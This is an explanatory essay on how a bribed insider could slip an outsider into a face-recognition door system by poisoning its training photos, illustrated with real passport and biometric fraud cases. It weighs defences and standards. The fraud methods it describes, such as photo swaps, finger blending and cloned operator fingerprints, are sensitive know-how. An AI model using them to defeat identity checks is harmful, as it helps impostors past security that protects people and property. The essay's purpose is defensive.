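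In South Africa, Department of Home Affairs officials sold passports that combined one person's identity with another person's face. BusinessTech's *How criminals make a mockery of passport security in South Africa* (2022) gives the minister's account. A fraudster recruited young citizens who were unlikely to travel abroad and an equal number of foreigners. They went to a Home Affairs office at night, where each citizen filled in an ordinary application and gave fingerprints. At the photo booth, the citizen stepped aside and the foreigner was photographed instead. Border officers compare the photo with the traveller's face, so the foreigner could use the passport.

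Nobody made the simple check that the person in the photo booth was the one who had just given the fingerprints.

A tip-off led the police to one of these groups. The National Prosecuting Authority's *Alleged Fraudulent Passport Syndicate Appeared In Court For Corruption* (2022) describes a sting operation at the Krugersdorp office, after which 27 people appeared in court. Citizens allegedly sold their identities for 500 rand, and the passports cost 40,000 rand each. Prosecutors charged two more officials in September 2026 and alleged that officials received 10,000 to 15,000 rand per application, according to The Citizen's *Home Affairs passport fraud* (2026).

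Other officials were caught after they or their customers approached the wrong people. The Department of Home Affairs' *Minister Leon Schreiber on sentence to an effective 12 years imprisonment* reports that Judy Zuma processed 192 fraudulent passports in 16 days in 2021 for 4,000 rand each. Zuma was arrested in a police sting after trying to bribe one of the department's anti-corruption officers. IOL's *Corrupt Home Affairs official went into the office during his leave* reports that Nhlanhla Mathebula, an official in White River, swapped photos late at night and even while on leave. The scheme was discovered when a customer mistook Mathebula's colleagues for Mathebula and asked them for a fake passport.

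In 2022, the department began requiring new passport holders to activate their passports with a fingerprint, but this did not end the fraud. The Citizen's *Passport fraud* (2026) reports the arrest of two former officials and a member of the public over ten alleged photo swaps in 2023. A citizen who had sold their identity could presumably return and give a genuine fingerprint. According to The Citizen's *Passport fraud syndicate busted*, the department says it now also verifies applicants' biometrics when it takes the photo. This check would close the original gap.

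India's Aadhaar register, which holds fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people, has had a different problem, the alleged misuse of operators' logins. Rediff's *Aadhaar Racket Busted In Rajasthan, One Arrested* (2026) describes a man accused of running an unauthorised enrolment centre with other operators' logins, rubber fingerprints and copied eye images. Police found the centre through intelligence. Hindustan Times' *ATS arrests mastermind of fake Aadhaar racket in West Bengal* reports 17 arrests over a network that allegedly obtained operators' logins by fraud and used them remotely to enrol ineligible people. Neither report mentions a bribed operator. In both cases, the system accepted a login as proof that the authorised operator was at work.

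The case most like an inserted identity comes from Nigeria's university entrance exam. BusinessDay explains that some candidates registered other people's fingerprints along with their own so that a substitute could sit the exam. *JAMB Panel Uncovers 4,251 Finger Blends, 190 AI Cheats In 2025 UTME* (Tyessi, 2025) reports that a committee counted 4,251 cases of this "finger blending" and 190 of morphed photos in 2025. The Guardian Nigeria's *AI-assisted image morphing, finger blending among 6,000 exam fraud cases* quotes the committee's chairman as blaming syndicates that included some test centres. Ordinary matching software can't detect such a mixture by comparing the prints in one record, because one person's fingers don't match each other either. Someone watching the scanner during registration could have noticed a second person's hand.

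These frauds all changed stored records, not the training data of an access classifier. It is unclear whether anyone has inserted an identity into a deployed classifier. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that it has not happened, since the South African cases came to light through a tip-off, a failed bribe and a confused customer. An outsider who quietly uses a door may never be exposed in any of these ways.

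### Approval by two people

The company can require two people from different departments to approve every addition to the authorised group. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance of being able to bribe any given approver, and an approver who hasn't been bribed catches every false entry. If the chances of bribing each approver are independent, requiring two approvers instead of one reduces the chance that a false entry gets through from 2% to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

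This calculation assumes that an approver who has not taken a bribe always refuses. In practice, approvers may sign because a colleague talks them into it or because they have stopped looking. If p is the chance of bribing an approver and r is the chance that an unbribed approver signs anyway, a false entry backed by at least one bribed approver gets through with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)r.

The first term covers two bribed approvers, and the second covers one bribed approver and one who goes along. With p at 2%, the results are:

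| Chance that an unbribed approver signs anyway | Chance that a false entry gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.43% |
| 25% | 1.02% |
| 50% | 2.00% |
| 100% | 3.96% |

If unbribed approvers sign without checking half of the time, requiring two approvers is no better than having one careful approver. If they skip the check more often than that, two approvers are worse, because the outsider can try to bribe either one and needs only one to accept.

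Bribery can also spread between colleagues. A fellow Home Affairs official allegedly recruited Zuma into the passport scheme. By June 2025, police in Durban had arrested 38 people over a similar scheme, including seven officials, according to Jacaranda FM's *More suspects arrested for corruption at Home Affairs in KZN* (2025). Approvers who share an office and a manager are therefore a poor choice, even if they count as independent under the rules.

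The company, not the requester, should also choose who approves each request. If each department has ten possible approvers, the chance that at least one is open to a bribe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An outsider who could find such a person whenever one existed would succeed in both departments about 3.3% of the time, even if everyone else checked carefully. The search is risky, however, because each honest person who receives an offer may report it. A confidential way to report offers costs little and increases that risk.

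South Africa's Special Investigating Unit (2026) recommended vetting all Home Affairs employees. Vetting lowers p, but it helps less when approvers are careless. If it halved p to 1%, the chance of a false entry would fall by three quarters with careful approvers, from 0.04% to 0.01%. With approvers who go along 25% of the time, it would fall by only about half, from 1.02% to 0.51%.

Auditors can measure how carefully approvers check requests by submitting false ones. If approvers reject all 20 test requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% for r, with 95% confidence. If r were that high, the chance of a false entry would rise from 0.04% to 0.63%. To get a lower limit, a company would have to send more test requests or keep testing for years. Approvers who know that some requests are tests may also check all of them more closely.

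The evidence approvers check matters as much as the number of approvers. In the passport fraud, the form showed a real citizen's name and fingerprints, so a second official who checked only the form would have approved it. At the company, one approver should confirm with the personnel department that the person being added works there, and the other should meet the person and compare their face with the photos. If 100 employees join each year and each approver spends ten minutes per person, this takes about 33 hours a year. Approvals will also be late when an approver is ill or on holiday. If the company allows exceptions for urgent cases, a bribed employee can easily avoid the checks by claiming that a case is urgent.

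### A signed log

Approval does not help if somebody can add photos directly to the training folder afterwards, as the bribed employee did. The training program therefore has to check each photo against a reliable record of approvals and reject any that are not in it.

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or remove old ones unnoticed. Each entry contains the new employee's name, the time, the approvers' digital signatures and a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of each photo. The log also links its entries with hashes:

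hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 300 out of 500, its hash and the 200 after it no longer fit. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a department that has no access to the log.

Before training, the program compares the photos in the folder with the log. It would find 20 photos without an approved entry and stop. The log also makes it harder to hide the insertion by deleting the outsider's photos after training, because their approved entry would remain.

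Nobody can tell from the log whether an approved entry is true. If two bribed approvers sign for the outsider, the log will contain a false entry, although it will also show who signed it.

Even that record can be misleading. The Indian government told Parliament that Aadhaar operators confirm every enrolment with their own fingerprint, which records who enrolled whom, where and when. But in 2017, police found a gang that had cloned operators' fingerprints to log in, according to NDTV. The record would then name an innocent operator. Approvers at the company should therefore sign with a physical security key, which is harder to copy than a fingerprint, and report a lost key at once.

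An administrator who can replace the training program can switch off its check, and one who can replace the finished model doesn't need to alter the photos. The company can make the door accept only a model file that two people have signed, but whoever maintains the door's software could remove that requirement. Keeping hashes instead of photos in the log reduces the privacy risk, because the company can delete a former employee's pictures without breaking the chain, but it then can't count the faces in that training set later.

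### Templates instead of retraining

The company can replace its classifier with a template system, so that adding photos to a training folder no longer lets anyone in. It can then compare the names in the template table with the personnel department's list every night, which would reveal a new entry for the outsider by the next morning.

The company would have to buy a network and trust its supplier, who could have planted a backdoor. It would also have to protect the table from theft. This is still worthwhile for most companies, because a nightly comparison of names takes almost no effort and a search for an extra face in a classifier's weights may fail.

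But comparing names does not reveal a false photo stored under a correct name, as happened with the South African passports. The company also has to check the templates periodically against new photos of its employees taken under supervision.

### Requiring a badge

If the door also requires a badge, the outsider needs one that the bribed employee may not be able to issue. When a separate department issues badges, the outsider has to get past two groups of people, much as with two approvers.

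How much a badge helps depends on the face recognition system. A two-class classifier does not identify anyone, so the outsider could use any employee's lost badge. A template system can check the face against only the badge owner's template, so the outsider would need a badge linked to the same record as the false template.

This also protects against accidental matches, because a stranger with a stolen badge gets only one chance of a false match instead of 500.

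Requiring a badge as well as a biometric scan slows entry, and lost badges have to be replaced. Employees who forget their badge will ask the guard to let them in, and a guard who regularly agrees becomes another person worth bribing. A badge also does not stop an outsider whose template is stored under a bribed employee's name, because the employee can lend the outsider their badge.

### Naming everyone who enters

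If a system records a name for each entry, the company can check whether that person could have been there. Suppose the outsider passes as employee 217, who is away on 30 of the year's 250 working days. If the outsider comes on random working days, each visit has a 12% chance of falling on a day when the employee is away. The chance that this happens at least once in ten visits is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

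If the door also records exits, the company can look for anyone recorded as entering twice without leaving in between. This can reveal the outsider on days when the employee is at work. A similar check against leave records might have exposed Mathebula, who processed applications while on leave.

These checks will also produce false alarms, for instance when somebody cancels a day off and nobody updates the record. If this affects one in 1,000 entries, a company with 500 entries a day has to investigate one case every two days. The larger weakness is that the outsider can avoid contradictions by learning the employee's schedule. An employee who takes part in the fraud can stay at home and let the outsider come in instead.

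If the company regularly sends employees a list of their own recorded visits, they can report any from a day they were away. This works only for employees who did not sell their identity, and in South Africa many citizens sold theirs for 500 rand.

A two-class classifier can't identify the person it admits, but the company can add a second network that compares each admitted person with the approved photos, records the closest employee, and raises an alarm if nobody is close enough. Like model pairing, this gives the company a picture of the person who caused the alarm. However, the company could then use the second network to control the door instead of the classifier.

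### Why liveness checks do not help

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a video or a mask. It may look for depth, small movements or the way skin reflects light. These checks help against someone who imitates an employee.

Even a perfect liveness check would let the outsider through, because the outsider shows their own face, which the system has learned to accept. Making the check stricter would reject more employees without making it more likely to reject the outsider.

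Liveness checks are more useful at enrolment. If the company accepts only pictures from a supervised camera with a liveness check, a bribed employee cannot upload photos that the outsider sent by email. The outsider has to come to the building, where other people may notice. This obstacle is limited, because the foreigners in the South African scheme came to the office in person, at night. The Special Investigating Unit found that officials helped foreigners get into Home Affairs offices and recommended stricter control over who enters. For the same reason, the company could switch off its enrolment camera outside working hours.

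### Periodic re-enrolment

The company can also make every enrolment expire once a year by taking new photos of everyone on the current authorised list and training a new classifier on these photos alone. An unnoticed insertion then lasts at most a year, or six months on average if it happens at a random time.

At five minutes per employee, photographing 500 people takes about 42 hours. Doing it every three months would cut the average time a secretly added entry lasts to six weeks, but would take about 167 hours a year. Many companies would find that too much work for a risk they may never face. A template system can spread the work over the year by giving each template its own expiry date, so an entry lapses unless its owner comes in for a new photo.

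Re-enrolment fails if the bribed employee runs it, because they can add the outsider's photos again. It can also fail if the engineers save time by continuing training from the old weights. The old classifier already admits the outsider, and a short round of further training on employees' photos is unlikely to change that. Training should therefore start from new random weights, or from a general network that the company obtained independently.

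### After a discovery

With a template system, the company can delete the false entry, but with a classifier it has to retrain from the approved list. Until the retraining is done, it can switch to badges and a guard, or add a separate face comparison that rejects the outsider.

Before changing anything, the company should store copies of the model, the folder and the logs where the suspect cannot reach them. The company may need these copies as evidence, and auditors can use them to look for other inserted people, since an employee who has taken one bribe may have taken others. In Zuma's case, the department flagged all 192 passports so that anyone who tried to use one at a border would face arrest.

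The company should then replace every copy of the classifier, including those at other doors and in backups. Otherwise, restoring an old backup after a power failure would also restore the outsider's access. After retraining, the company can test whether the removal worked by using several new photos of the outsider, but this test won't detect anyone else the employee may have added.

### Standards and law

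NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) cover online services used by US federal agencies. They do not specifically address doors, but organisations may apply them to physical access where appropriate, and private companies can choose to follow them. The guidelines require an organisation whose identity system uses machine learning to tell those who rely on it how it trained its models, which datasets it used, how often it updates the models and what its tests found. A buyer would learn from this that the system uses a photo folder to learn whom to admit, but a description of the dataset would not reveal 20 false labels.

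NIST comes closest to addressing bribery in its volume on enrolment. It warns that collusion is possible whenever staff take part in enrolment decisions, and requires controls to prevent and detect it, but does not specify which ones. Organisations must also have reasonable assurance that a biometric sample comes from the applicant, the check that was missing in the passport fraud. They must notify each newly enrolled person at a verified address and explain how to object if that person did not take part in the enrolment.

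NIST also lets organisations search their database for people who have already enrolled under another name. This can catch someone with two identities, but not an outsider enrolling for the first time.

For logging in, NIST allows biometrics only with a physical device, and organisations must offer a non-biometric alternative. The false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and face recognition also needs a liveness test to detect photos and masks. Of these rules, only the device requirement would hinder someone secretly added to the training list. The company's classifier could meet the required error rate and pass every liveness test while still admitting the outsider.

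Companies can have an assessor check whether they comply with the new requirements. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned these requirements into criteria for assessors, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a non-binding taxonomy of attacks and defences. It distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers for a few chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which relies on a trigger pattern. Secretly adding a person to the training list fits targeted poisoning better, because it uses no trigger pattern. Its recommended protections include access controls for training data, records of where the data came from, and technical filters.

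Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including some kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.

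Article 15 may not apply to the company's door. Under the Act's recitals, remote biometric identification does not include systems that only confirm a person's identity for access to premises. A classifier that admits people without identifying them does not quite fit this wording, but the exclusion would probably cover it too. Article 15 would then not specifically require the company to protect its training photos from poisoning, and the company would have to decide how many of these safeguards are worth their cost.
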